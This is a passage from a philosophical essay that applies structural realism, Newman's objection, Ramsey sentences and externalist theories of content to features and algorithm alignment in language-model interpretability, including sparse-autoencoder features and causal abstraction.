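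Even with the causal profile added, only links to words distinguish the three features in the network that plays rock, paper, scissors. If content were only internal role, all three would have the same content. A defender of the role account therefore has to include the network's inputs and outputs. Ned Block's version included them from the start, since he required concepts to mediate between what a system senses and what it does. A language model's anchored profile includes inputs and outputs, but they are words, and Millière and Buckner point out that words aren't straightforwardly sensations or actions.

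### Content as correspondence

A different account starts from a resemblance between relations inside a system and relations outside it. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a precise definition. Take some vehicles with a relation *V* among them, and some outside things with a relation *H* among them. There is a *structural correspondence* if we can assign to each vehicle *v* an outside thing *m*(*v*) so that, for every pair of vehicles,

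*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) holds exactly when *H*(*m*(*v*₁), *m*(*v*₂)) holds.

Suppose the activation along one direction is 1 when a prompt mentions the Battle of Hastings, 4 when it mentions the French Revolution, and 6 when it mentions the Moon landing. If *V* is "greater than" and *H* is "later than", these numbers correspond to the dates of the events. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions that track time in roughly this way in real language models. But the three numbers correspond equally well to the heights of three hills.

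Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether correspondences could allow a model that has encountered only text to represent things other than text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that this is impossible. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It might reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the word with the fruit. Williams thinks a correspondence might supply the connection, but only if the model *exploits* it. He takes two conditions from the philosopher Nicholas Shea:

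- *Causal sensitivity.* Later processing must respond to the internal relation. The neurons in someone's brain might differ slightly in colour, and their hues might happen to mirror something in the surroundings. They wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to the hues.
- *Success relevance.* The system's success at its task must depend on how well the internal relation matches the outside one. Distances between the states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this doesn't help the frog catch flies.

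There is some evidence that later layers are causally sensitive to at least some relations between vectors. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found that models answering questions about capital cities add a particular vector in certain layers, which changes "Poland" into "Warsaw". If "Poland" were at (1, 2) and "Warsaw" at (3, 3), this vector would be (2, 1), and adding it to "China" at (4, 0) should give "Beijing" at (6, 1). When they added the real vector to other countries, it often produced the right capital or at least made it more likely, although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

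Success relevance is harder to establish because the vectors may correspond both to the relation between countries and their capitals and to the statistical relation between the words for them. The statistical relation mirrors the geographical one because people write about geography. A model might use only the statistics, in which case its match with the world would be a side effect. To separate the two, Williams proposes an experiment in which researchers adjust the geometry of a layer, first to match the facts more closely and then to match the word statistics more closely, and see which helps the model more. The facts and the word statistics should differ for a country like Australia, which people probably mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

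Yida Chen and colleagues have done part of this. When they moved a model's activations for city names away from the cities' true latitudes and longitudes, the model became much worse at naming the countries the cities are in. Moving the activations closer helped a little. But they didn't compare these effects with those of word statistics, so the result doesn't show which correspondence the model uses. Williams concludes only that text-only models might represent the world in this way.

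Evidence that two models share a geometry can't answer this question either. Landau and Keren discuss the well-known hypothesis that large models converge on one representation of reality. The main evidence for it is that different models agree closely on which inputs are similar to each other, but this agreement doesn't determine what any state represents. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), models with similar geometries may not even be sensitive to the same property of the input.

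If content is an exploited correspondence, the profile we have defined contains only part of what determines content. The causal profile covers causal sensitivity, but success relevance depends on facts about the network's surroundings and task, which Williams calls "extrinsic". The anchored profile comes closest, but it connects a feature to the word "Warsaw" rather than to the city.

### Two identical networks

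According to a third group of theories, called *externalist*, content depends on a system's surroundings and history, so it can differ even when nothing inside the system does. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is made of something he called XYZ instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes the same as H₂O, and people there call it "water". Putnam concluded that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if no speaker on either planet can tell the liquids apart.

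Now suppose that engineers on each planet train a language model, using the same architecture, the same initial weights and the same texts in the same order. All the texts date from before 1750, so none reveals what either liquid is made of. Training is arithmetic, so both models end up with the same weights. Each has a feature that is active on "water", "river" and "thirst", and the two features have the same coordinates, inner products with their neighbours, causes and effects, and relations to every word.

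In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) describes a similar case, in which two physically identical thinkers have no senses and communicate only in language. He thinks the one on Earth refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ, because each is connected to a liquid through the people whose words it receives. He sees no obvious reason why language models should be different, if they can refer to anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) takes a similar view of names. "Paris" refers to Paris because of the history of people's use of the name, and the computations that involve the symbol don't determine what it refers to.

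If the externalists are right, two features can share their geometric, causal and anchored profiles and still differ in content. This difference can't be intrinsic, because the two networks are duplicates. One network is related to H₂O through the people who wrote its texts, and the other is related in the same way to XYZ. So on this view, a feature's content depends on a further relation that isn't part of its profile.

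This is nearly the opposite of what an epistemic structural realist needs. An engineer could know every intrinsic fact about the machine and still not know what the feature represents. She could find out by asking a chemist to analyse the local water.

Not everyone accepts that the contents differ. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) grants that "water" means different things on the two planets, but adds that "the real question is to whom". The difference has no effect inside either network, and *Understanding AI* (2024) describes content of this kind, usually called *wide* content, as causally inert. Both models would give the same answer to every prompt, so wide content can't explain why a model produced one word rather than another. It can still affect whether the answer is true. Suppose both models print that water can't be split into simpler substances, as most people believed in 1750. This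 is false on Earth, but true on Twin Earth if nothing can split XYZ.

Others doubt that either model refers to a liquid. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Saul Kripke held that someone who borrows a word from other people must intend to use it for the same thing, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner report two replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because engineers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. If both replies fail, the two features don't differ in what they refer to, so Twin Earth doesn't undermine premise 4.

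Chalmers also allows for *narrow* content, which depends only on a system's internal states. The two water features would share the same narrow content, roughly "the clear liquid around here". Duplicate networks never differ in narrow content, so it is intrinsic to the whole network. But it isn't an intrinsic nature of the feature, because it depends on how the feature is connected to the rest of the network.

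### Training history

History can also make a difference to content in actual language models. These models first learn to predict the next word or word-piece in existing text, and many are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Williams argues that these two kinds of training give a model different tasks. Prediction training rewards likely words, whether or not they make true sentences, while raters can reward an answer because it is true.

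He imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but few people have heard about it yet. A model trained before the move still prints "Warsaw". This is a mistake if the model's task is to give true answers, but not if its task is to continue text in the most likely way, because most people would still write "Warsaw". The same output could therefore be an error in one network but not in another with identical weights and different training.

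This complicates the Twin Earth case. If the two models have learned only to predict text, and the texts are the same, then their tasks are the same too, and success at those tasks gives no reason to assign content about H₂O rather than XYZ. (Williams allows that such a model might still rely on facts about the world as a step towards predicting text.) But suppose raters on both planets then give identical ratings, rewarding answers on Earth for being true of H₂O and on Twin Earth for being true of XYZ. The weights still match, but the conditions for success differ. On Williams's approach, wide content therefore depends on why training kept a disposition, as well as on where the words came from.

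A network could also lack a history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp accidentally produces a perfect copy of a man. On the classical version of the view that content depends on history, the copy's brain states represent nothing. A random number generator could similarly happen to produce the weights of a trained model. Landau and Keren report Shea's reply that the copy has no settled content at first but acquires it through learning and successful interaction with its surroundings. Engineers usually stop changing a model's weights once it is in use, so the accidental network might never learn. But Shea also counts processes that help a system persist as sources of content, and people might keep and copy the network because its answers are good. Its features could then gain content without its weights changing.

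### Whether the argument is now true by definition

We have now added correspondences, surroundings and training history to the profile, each time because the profile seemed to leave something out. A critic could object that premise 4 can no longer be false. Representing water is a relation between a feature and a liquid, so a profile that includes every relation includes content, whatever content turns out to be. The collapse argument would then hold by definition, and we would learn nothing about neural networks from it.

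The objection succeeds if "represents water" is on the list. The best reply is to list only relations that we can describe without mentioning content, such as which texts the model learned from, what liquid the writers drank, which answers the raters rewarded and why, and which correspondences the model's later layers use. This reply makes the substantive claim that these facts together determine what the feature represents. Anyone who thinks that no such relations determine meaning will deny it. The disjunction problem could also defeat it. If "Golden Gate Bridge" and "large red bridge" fit all the listed relations equally well, then either the feature has no determinate content or the list is incomplete.

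The requirement that the network exploit a correspondence also keeps the list fairly short, since it excludes the asteroids. Artiga thinks this requirement is too easy to meet, and gives the example of a cricket that escapes from bats using a cell that switches on when it detects ultrasound. The cell's two states correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, and the cricket survives because they do, so on a weak reading it exploits a structural correspondence. On a stricter reading, the system must use the relations between the vehicles, as a traveller uses the distances between dots on a map and not only the fact that each dot stands for a city. The vector that changes countries into capitals may meet the stricter requirement, but a feature that only switches on for words about rain doesn't. Artiga's example is a problem for anyone who wants to separate real representations from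 simple detectors, but it matters less here, because even the weak reading connects the cricket's cell to ultrasound and not to everything in the universe.

Premise 4 also still rules something out, however many outside relations we add to the profile. It implies that a feature has no intrinsic nature beyond its profile. We can test whether a proposed remainder is intrinsic without consulting the profile, by asking whether duplicates could differ in it. The wide content of the water feature is extrinsic because duplicates could differ in it. A layer's coordinates are intrinsic by this test, so adding outside relations to the profile doesn't include them. We set them aside because they make almost no difference to what the network computes.

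The wider profile makes the conclusion harder to use. Under the original profile, an engineer could in principle learn everything about a feature from the weights and a list of words. If content depends on training and surroundings, she also needs records of how people produced the texts and ratings, and facts about the places they were writing about. Chalmers suggests giving an interpreter these facts where they are available and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks would lose little explanatory power.

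## Whether purely structural knowledge is trivial

Step 5 of the argument about features equates knowing a feature with knowing its full relational profile. If relational knowledge is trivial, this step achieves little even if it is correct. Newman's objection to structural realism suggests that relational knowledge might be trivial, and a 2025 theorem raises a similar problem for neural networks.

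### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell defended his view that we can know only the formal features of the relations among unperceived things. On this view, the most we can claim is that some relation *R* with a certain structure *W* holds among them. Newman objected in 1928 that this is true of any things, provided there are the right number of them.

Consider the pattern shared by three people of different heights, in which one item is related to two others and one of those is related to the other. Now take a teapot, the Moon and a particular electron. In standard set theory a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, and the set

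{(teapot, Moon), (teapot, electron), (Moon, electron)}

has exactly this pattern. We don't have to examine the three things to know that. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations on them. Six of these have the pattern, one for each order in which we could list the objects. Someone who learns that some relation or other has this pattern among the members of a set learns only that the set has three members.

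The same holds for larger structures. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, some relation connects the features exactly as friendship connects the people in a town of 32,768. If Russell were right, we could discover only how many things there are. But scientists do discover structure. Newman's example is whether matter consists of atoms, which takes evidence to answer.

Russell might answer that he meant a real relation, not an arbitrary list of pairs. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, explain Newman's reply. If we want a relation that connects one object to three others, we can name that object with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters. "Has a name from a different alphabet" then connects exactly the right objects, and it is a real relation, although an unimportant one. Russell can't exclude it as unimportant, because on his theory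 we know nothing about these relations except which things they connect. Newman thought it absurd to make importance one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world, and Demopoulos and Friedman agree with him. Rudolf Carnap, who met the same difficulty in 1928, came close to doing this when he proposed to treat "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that we can experience, as a basic concept of logic.

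Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He wrote that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed. He added that he had never really meant them. He had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that we can perceive this relation of overlap. In that case we know at least one relation by more than its form.

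Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes a reading of structural realism on which we know how the relations among some objects are structured but not which object is which. Such knowledge is far from trivial, but how informative a structural claim is depends on whether it specifies the relation. For any three things, some relation assigns the nine numbers in the Gram matrix of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ to their pairs. If we instead claim that the vectors' inner products are these nine numbers, the claim is true of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ but false of the three vectors at 120 degrees to one another. Step 5 needs claims of this second kind, so it avoids Newman's objection only if we may specify the relation.

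### Ramsey sentences

Philosophers now usually discuss the objection in terms of *Ramsey sentences*. We divide a theory's vocabulary into observational terms *O* and theoretical terms *T*, and write the theory as Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ). The Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with a variable:

∃*t*₁ … ∃*t*ₘ Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ).

A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if some properties and relations, whatever they are, do what the theory requires of them. Frigg and Votsis give the example of the law that bodies with opposite charges attract each other. If we replace "positive", "negative" and "attract" with variables, the result is true whatever the world is like, because we can replace "positive" with a property that nothing has.

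We get a more informative example if we keep "attract" as an observational term and add that a certain glass rod is positively charged and a certain piece of amber is negatively charged. The Ramsey sentence is then:

*There are properties X and Y such that the rod has X, the amber has Y, and anything with X attracts anything with Y.*

The Ramsey sentence is false if the rod doesn't attract the amber and true if it does, because *X* could be the property of being that rod and *Y* the property of being that piece of amber. It is therefore equivalent to "the rod attracts the amber", and we have lost everything the theory told us about charge.

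Demopoulos and Friedman argue that this happens in general. If a theory is consistent, all its observational consequences are true, and the right number of things exist, then its Ramsey sentence follows by logic and set theory. If a theory's structure is its Ramsey sentence, Worrall's compromise amounts to believing the theory's predictions and a claim about how many things exist.

Some structural realists accept much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall and Elie Zahar agree that the Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content, but argue that empirical content in their sense is enough for a form of realism. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis replies that the charge of triviality doesn't show that structural claims are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for.

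For a neural network, the result depends on what counts as observational. If only the network's input and output words count, then structural knowledge of its interior amounts to knowledge of its behaviour and its size. If an engineer's readings of weights and activations also count, then structural knowledge can be reduced to observational content without becoming trivial, because that content includes the geometric and causal profiles. But researchers usually also want to know what algorithm the network uses, and something like Newman's problem returns for that question.

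### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. It could first compare the items in each pair, giving results *v*₁ and *v*₂, and then answer "yes" if *v*₁ = *v*₂ and "no" otherwise.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that translates a layer's activation into a new list of variables. They assign some of these variables to *v*₁ and others to *v*₂. Suppose one input has two matching pairs, so the answer is "yes", and in another input the first pair doesn't match, so *v*₁ is false. If we run the algorithm on the first input but take *v*₁ from the second, the answer changes to "no". To make the corresponding change in the network, researchers translate both inputs' activations, copy the variables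 for *v*₁ from the second to the first, translate the result back, and run the later layers. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this method with linear maps, essentially rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that one can then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

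- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They think these conditions are reasonable and show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second condition if numbers have unlimited precision.

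A small example shows why the result is plausible. Suppose a layer with two neurons is always in one of four states, and we use either of two look-up tables as the alignment map:

| Which pairs match | State | Table A: *v*₁, *v*₂ | Table B: answer, *v*₁ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 5) | true, true | yes, true | yes |
| First only | (2, 0) | true, false | no, true | no |
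| Second only | (4, 3) | false, true | no, false | no |
| Neither | (0, 2) | false, false | yes, false | yes |

If we start with (1, 5) and take *v*₁ from (4, 3), table A gives "false, true", which translates back into (4, 3), and the network outputs "no", as it should. Every other swap works too, and every swap also works with table B. Under table A, the layer contains two comparisons that the network has not yet combined, whereas under table B it already contains the final answer.

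Linear maps don't have this freedom. If we use the first coordinate for *v*₁ and the second for *v*₂, the same swap produces (4, 5), a state the network has never been in, so it may not answer "no". A rotation is sure to work if the four states are the corners of a rectangle, with *v*₁ changing along one side and *v*₂ along the other. That arrangement would be a fact about the layer, since the states could have been arranged differently.

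### Results on random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested the pair-matching task on a small three-layer network that solved it more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, accuracy for algorithms that compare pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which might have suggested where the network does its comparisons. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent even in a network with random weights.

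For one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, no map did better than about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, because further tests suggested that the layer contained the information.

Their other task used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of every size while their weights were still random. The largest model began to succeed at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from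 the start. With linear maps, the alignment roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. A random network can't identify who received the mango, so the alignment map must have supplied much of that ability. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that hadn't occurred in the map's training.

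### How far the parallel goes

The theorem closely resembles the result about Ramsey sentences. When we claim that a network implements an algorithm, the inputs and outputs are like observational terms and the algorithm's variables are like theoretical terms. With unrestricted maps, we claim only that something in the network plays the role of each variable. A Ramsey sentence is true if the theory's predictions are true and the world contains the right number of things. Similarly, an alignment exists if the network gives the right answers, has enough neurons, and meets the theorem's other conditions. In both cases, a more detailed account of the interior needs no further evidence, provided it fits.

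But an alignment map has to satisfy requirements that Newman's relations don't. It must be reversible, treat each layer separately, keep the algorithm's steps in the network's causal order, and leave the inputs and outputs fixed. These requirements exclude some alignments. For example, if a layer contains only the final answer, no map can recover from it whether the first pair matched, and an algorithm with ten successive steps can't be mapped onto a network with three layers.

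The failure on new names has no counterpart in Newman's argument either. His relation is a complete list of pairs, so there are no new cases to test it on. Researchers have to learn an alignment map from a sample of inputs, and a map that works only on those inputs has probably memorised them.

The only claims about a network that the theorem risks making trivial are those that say some function of its state plays a certain role. Tables A and B assign different meanings to the state (1, 5), but the layer is in that state whichever table we use. Its weights and the inner products of its features don't depend on the table either. Step 5 is therefore safe for the geometric profile, but less safe if the causal profile includes a feature's role in an algorithm.

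### Anchors and mixed relations

Known inputs and outputs don't solve the problem on their own. Ramsey sentences retain the observational terms, and Sutter and colleagues kept their networks' inputs and outputs fixed. In the rock, paper, scissors network, one word was enough to identify all three features only because we also knew which relation connects them in a circle, not just that some relation does.

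In *Ramseyfication and theoretical content* (2006), Melia and Saatsi suggest keeping more of a theory's vocabulary. Some predicates are *mixed*, meaning they apply to both observable and unobservable things. "Extended" is an example, because tables have a size and so might the things that make them up. If we replace only the purely theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence still includes claims about the sizes of unobservable things, and these could be false even if every prediction is true. William Demopoulos replied in 2011 that the content of such a sentence is still just the theory's observational content and a claim about how many things there are.

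For features, "inner product" is a mixed term. It applies to a feature and the vector for "umbrella", and also to two features deep inside the network. If we keep the term, we might predict every word the network produces and still be wrong that *f*₁ and *f*₂ have an inner product of 0.6. Demopoulos's reply has less force here than in physics, because an engineer can calculate the inner product of any two features from their coordinates, so such claims are part of the observational content anyway.

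### Natural relations and linear maps

Another way to avoid triviality is to let the Ramsey sentence range only over natural or causal properties. In the example of the rod and the amber, being that particular rod would no longer make the sentence true, because it is hardly a natural property in the way that charge is.

Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, reports that Melia and Saatsi reject this restriction and prefer to add expressions such as "it is physically necessary that". We would then claim that anything with *X* must attract anything with *Y*, as a matter of physical law. Yudell argues that their solution works only with the restriction they reject, so structural realism may need natural properties after all. Demopoulos objects to the whole strategy. He thinks that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural, and that an ordinary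 theory is significant whether or not we believe in natural relations. For example, we learn something from "opposite charges attract" before we have decided whether charge is a natural property.

In a network, restricting alignment maps to linear functions is much like admitting only natural relations. The restriction helps, since linear maps came nowhere near a perfect alignment in the random language models. But they sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find linear maps intuitively appealing because the results follow the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally. The restriction also risks circularity, because if we use only linear maps, we can't find out whether a network represents things linearly.

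Networks can also represent things in ways that are neither linear nor artificial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes a symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. No rotation separates symbol from position, yet we can still make true and useful claims about this code, which supports Demopoulos's objection. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence against linearity is stronger, and cite models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so this example doesn't count against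 linear maps.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. They are willing to count a network as implementing an algorithm whenever any alignment exists, because an alignment gives researchers control by specifying what to change in the network to produce the effect of changing *v*₁. But they think only some of these alignments explain how the network succeeds.

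Their example is a circuit for the pair-matching task. One component checks whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer from all four items at once. No component checks the second pair by itself. We can still work out that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first component's result equals the final answer. With a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to change *v*₁ in this circuit, we would have to alter how the other component computes the answer. Most people would deny that the circuit really compares the pairs separately.

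Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to what we expect from a good explanation. Suppose a child solves the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she compares each pair separately, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell whether two arrows match. If she uses some other method, we have less reason to expect her to succeed. So an explanation should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. They think such predictions require variables that are native to how the system works. As evidence they cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find such variables and could then predict how models would handle variants of a task.

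I think this is the most useful reply, because it gives researchers something to test. The alignments that failed on new names fail this test too. But Geiger and colleagues overstate how hard trivial alignments are to find. They report that reversible networks couldn't learn the necessary maps, which is true only of the algorithm that copies the first item.

Under this reply, whether an alignment explains anything depends on what we want to predict. Someone interested only in a fixed list of inputs has no reason to prefer one perfect alignment to another. Geiger and colleagues accept this drawback. Their term "native" also plays much the same role as "natural", and we still need to know which variables are native to a network.

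### Which relations the network uses

All these proposals privilege some relations over others, and so rely on the kind of non-structural assumption that Psillos thinks any talk of "the structure" requires. In the 2006 version of his paper, Psillos rejects the claim that only structure can be known. The teapot, the Moon and the electron stand in 512 relations, and nothing in the sets of pairs marks any one relation as privileged, so choosing one adds something to the structure.

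In a network, we might choose which relations count by looking at the network's own operations. Each neuron takes the inner product of a state with its weights, so the inner product is a relation the network uses. No operation depends on which alphabet we use to name the features.

It is less obvious that the network uses the inner products between features. Let *f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let a later neuron have weights 2 and 1. One unit of either feature raises the neuron's input by 2. If we double the first coordinate of every vector in the stream and halve the neuron's first weight, the features become (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.8), the weights become 1 and 1, and either feature still raises the input by 2. But the inner product of the features changes from 0.6 to 2.4. If the network only added vectors and applied weights to them, the Gram matrix would depend on an arbitrary choice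 of scale for each axis.

Normalisation removes this freedom. RMSNorm divides a state by a multiple of its length, and the squared length of 2*f*₁ + 5*f*₂ is

2² + 5² + 2 × 2 × 5 × 0.6 = 41,

where 0.6 is the inner product of the two features. After the change of scale, the squared length of this state is 116, about 2.8 times as large, while that of *f*₁ alone is 4 times as large. No single correction for length could restore both. The inner products between features therefore affect what the network computes, and we don't have to declare them important ourselves.

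Psillos could rightly reply that we have still relied on the non-structural fact that this machine adds, multiplies and divides these particular numbers. If we knew only the abstract pattern of the arithmetic, then by Newman's argument any large enough collection of things would contain relations with the same pattern. Someone who knows a feature's profile must therefore also know which relations the profile describes. An engineer can find out which operations the machine performs, so they aren't a hidden nature of the feature.

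The operations determine less clearly which algorithm the network runs. In the four-state layer, the later weights turn (1, 5) into "yes" whether we describe that state as two matching comparisons or as a finished answer. Evidence for preferring table A to table B would have to come from new inputs, further training, or the steps by which the later layers reach "yes".

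## Whether a feature stays the same when its neighbours change

According to premise 1 of the argument about features, we say what a feature is by giving its direction, its norm and its relations to other things. Those things include the other features in the dictionary, which can change while the feature itself seems to stay the same. Suppose someone retrains the SAE for the two-neuron layer, and the only change is that *f*₃ moves from (0, 1) to (−0.6, 0.8). The vectors *f*₁ = (1, 0) and *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) stay the same, but the inner product of *f*₂ with *f*₃ falls from 0.8 to 0.28, and that of *f*₁ with *f*₃ falls from 0 to −0.6, so both features have a new geometric profile.

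In a dictionary of 32,768 features, moving one vector changes the profile of every other feature, except any that are perpendicular to the change. Retraining moves almost all of the vectors at least slightly. If a feature is its full relational profile, no feature stays the same after retraining. A woman who moves house and gets new neighbours is still the same woman, because there is more to her than where she lives. Defenders of premise 4 can't say this about a feature, because they hold that it is nothing more than its profile.

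### Gin and cocktails

Philosophers call an account *holistic* if it makes what each thing is depend on all the others. Chakravartty's account of causal properties is holistic because a property's dispositions to enter into relations with other properties make it what it is, and those other properties depend on further properties in the same way.

Psillos (2012), in *Semirealism or Neo-Aristotelianism?*, objects that on this account we could never identify any property, because we would first have to identify the others. He compares it to defining gin only by the cocktails it goes into, and every other drink in the same way, which would leave us unable to tell which drink goes into which cocktail. He also asks which property a physicist detects when she measures something, if each property depends on the rest for its identity. He thinks she can measure mass only because she can pick it out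 independently of the whole web of properties, for instance as resistance to acceleration.

Chakravartty (2012), in *Realism in the Desert and in the Jungle*, accepts the holism but denies that it does any harm. He separates how we recognise a property from what makes it that property. He can recognise his friend Stathis in a crowd by face, although there is more to Stathis than his face. In the same way, a physicist can recognise a mass by its effect on a balance without listing everything else mass does.

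This answers the worry about measurement, but Psillos had already objected that recognising a property doesn't explain what makes it different from the others. Simple algebra suggests that a set of relations can sometimes explain the difference. If *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1, then *x* is 3 and *y* is 2, although neither equation alone gives either value. So a holistic definition need not be circular in a damaging way. The method fails, however, if the equations are symmetrical. From *x* + *y* = 5 and *xy* = 6, we learn that the numbers are 2 and 3 but not which is which. The features in the rock, paper, scissors network had the same problem until we connected one of them to a word. Holism also makes identity fragile. If we change only *x* − *y* = 1 to *x* − *y* = 3, both unknowns change, to *x* = 4 and *y* = 1.

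Chakravartty points out that a body has mass even when no force acts on it. This helps more with fragility, because it makes a property depend on potential relations rather than actual ones. Psillos doubts that anything determines what these potential relations are if they never become actual.

An engineer can calculate what a feature's inner products would be if its neighbours were elsewhere. The inner product of *f*₂ with any vector (*x*, *y*) is 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, and this formula stays the same when *f*₃ moves. So if the geometric profile contains potential inner products instead of actual ones, *f*₂ remains the same feature after the change. However, the formula contains the coordinates of *f*₂, which mean something only relative to the rest of the network. The solution therefore works when someone retrains the dictionary and leaves the network alone. If the network itself changes, its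 weights and word vectors move too, and there is no fixed background against which *f*₂ has stayed in place.

### Whether similarity is enough

We could also count a feature as the same after retraining if its old and new profiles are similar. Philosophers have argued about this approach for concepts. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space, much as a face might be represented by a point in a space whose dimensions include the width of the nose. No two people have exactly the same space, but Churchland thought similar positions were enough for them to understand each other.

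Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that similarity can't replace identity. Things are similar only in some respect, and it can matter which. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but few people would pay the same for it. Similarity also isn't transitive. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't much like explosions.

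The same thing happens with the usual test for matching features, which counts two decoder vectors as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. If three unit vectors lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, because the cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71. But the first and third are perpendicular, so they don't match. If matching vectors were always the same feature, the first and third would have to be the same feature too.

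Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity isn't defined between spaces with different dimensions. Suppose you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, and someone else has never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that theirs lacks, and nothing in the geometry determines how much this matters. Churchland answered with a method by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which compares the distances among one network's states with the distances among another's, so it works even if the networks have different numbers of neurons. Townsend (2023) later extended it to compare networks with various configurations. Fodor and Lepore think the method compares brain states and doesn't show whether they have the same content.

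That complaint matters less for features, because a feature as defined here is a vehicle and not a content, but another of their arguments applies directly. Suppose a pattern of activity in a small brain causes an animal to flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain, the pattern may no longer cause flight, because its effect depends on what else the neurons connect to. The same can happen in a network. A later neuron with weights 2 and 1 receives an input of 2 for each unit of activation along *f*₂. If retraining changes its weights to −4 and 3, it receives −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0. The direction and norm of *f*₂ are the same, but the feature no longer affects this neuron.

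Defenders of holism about word meaning have a reply to the problem of different spaces. According to Grindrod, people who work with these spaces treat two of them as capturing a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if the coordinates and number of dimensions differ. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, distinguish a change in a word's absolute position from a change in its distances to other words, and argue that only the second could threaten communication. They built two small language models and tracked both kinds of change as they enlarged the collections of text. They found that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently people use it.

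This is a good answer to the claim that any change is a total change, but it is harder to apply to features. We can recognise a word's neighbours in both spaces by their spelling, whereas the neighbours of a dictionary feature are other unlabelled features, which we would also have to match. Researchers therefore compare features by the directions of their decoder vectors or by the inputs that activate them. The experiments show that features are often similar in one of these respects but not the other.

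### The same network with a different seed

Before training, an SAE's weights are set to random numbers that depend on a *seed*. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with different seeds learn substantially different features from the same model and data. That year, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that SAE features aren't canonical units of analysis, partly because changing the size of the dictionary produces different features.

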